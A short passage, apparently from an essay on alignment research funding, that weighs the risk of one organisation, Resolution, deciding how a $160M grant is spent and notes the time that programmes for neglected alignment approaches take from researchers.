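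The risk is that one organisation then decides how to spend a great deal of money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* mentions a small regranting budget, partly for alignment research outside the organisation, but Resolution will choose who gets it. Resolution says it hopes to make progress or find evidence of why alignment is hard, so other researchers could learn something even if it fails.

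Programmes for neglected approaches also take time from people who could be doing research. The few people who can judge an unfamiliar alignment idea often have ideas of their own that they would rather pursue. Shimi left Refine after one round to do his own research. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving and other members of the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project.
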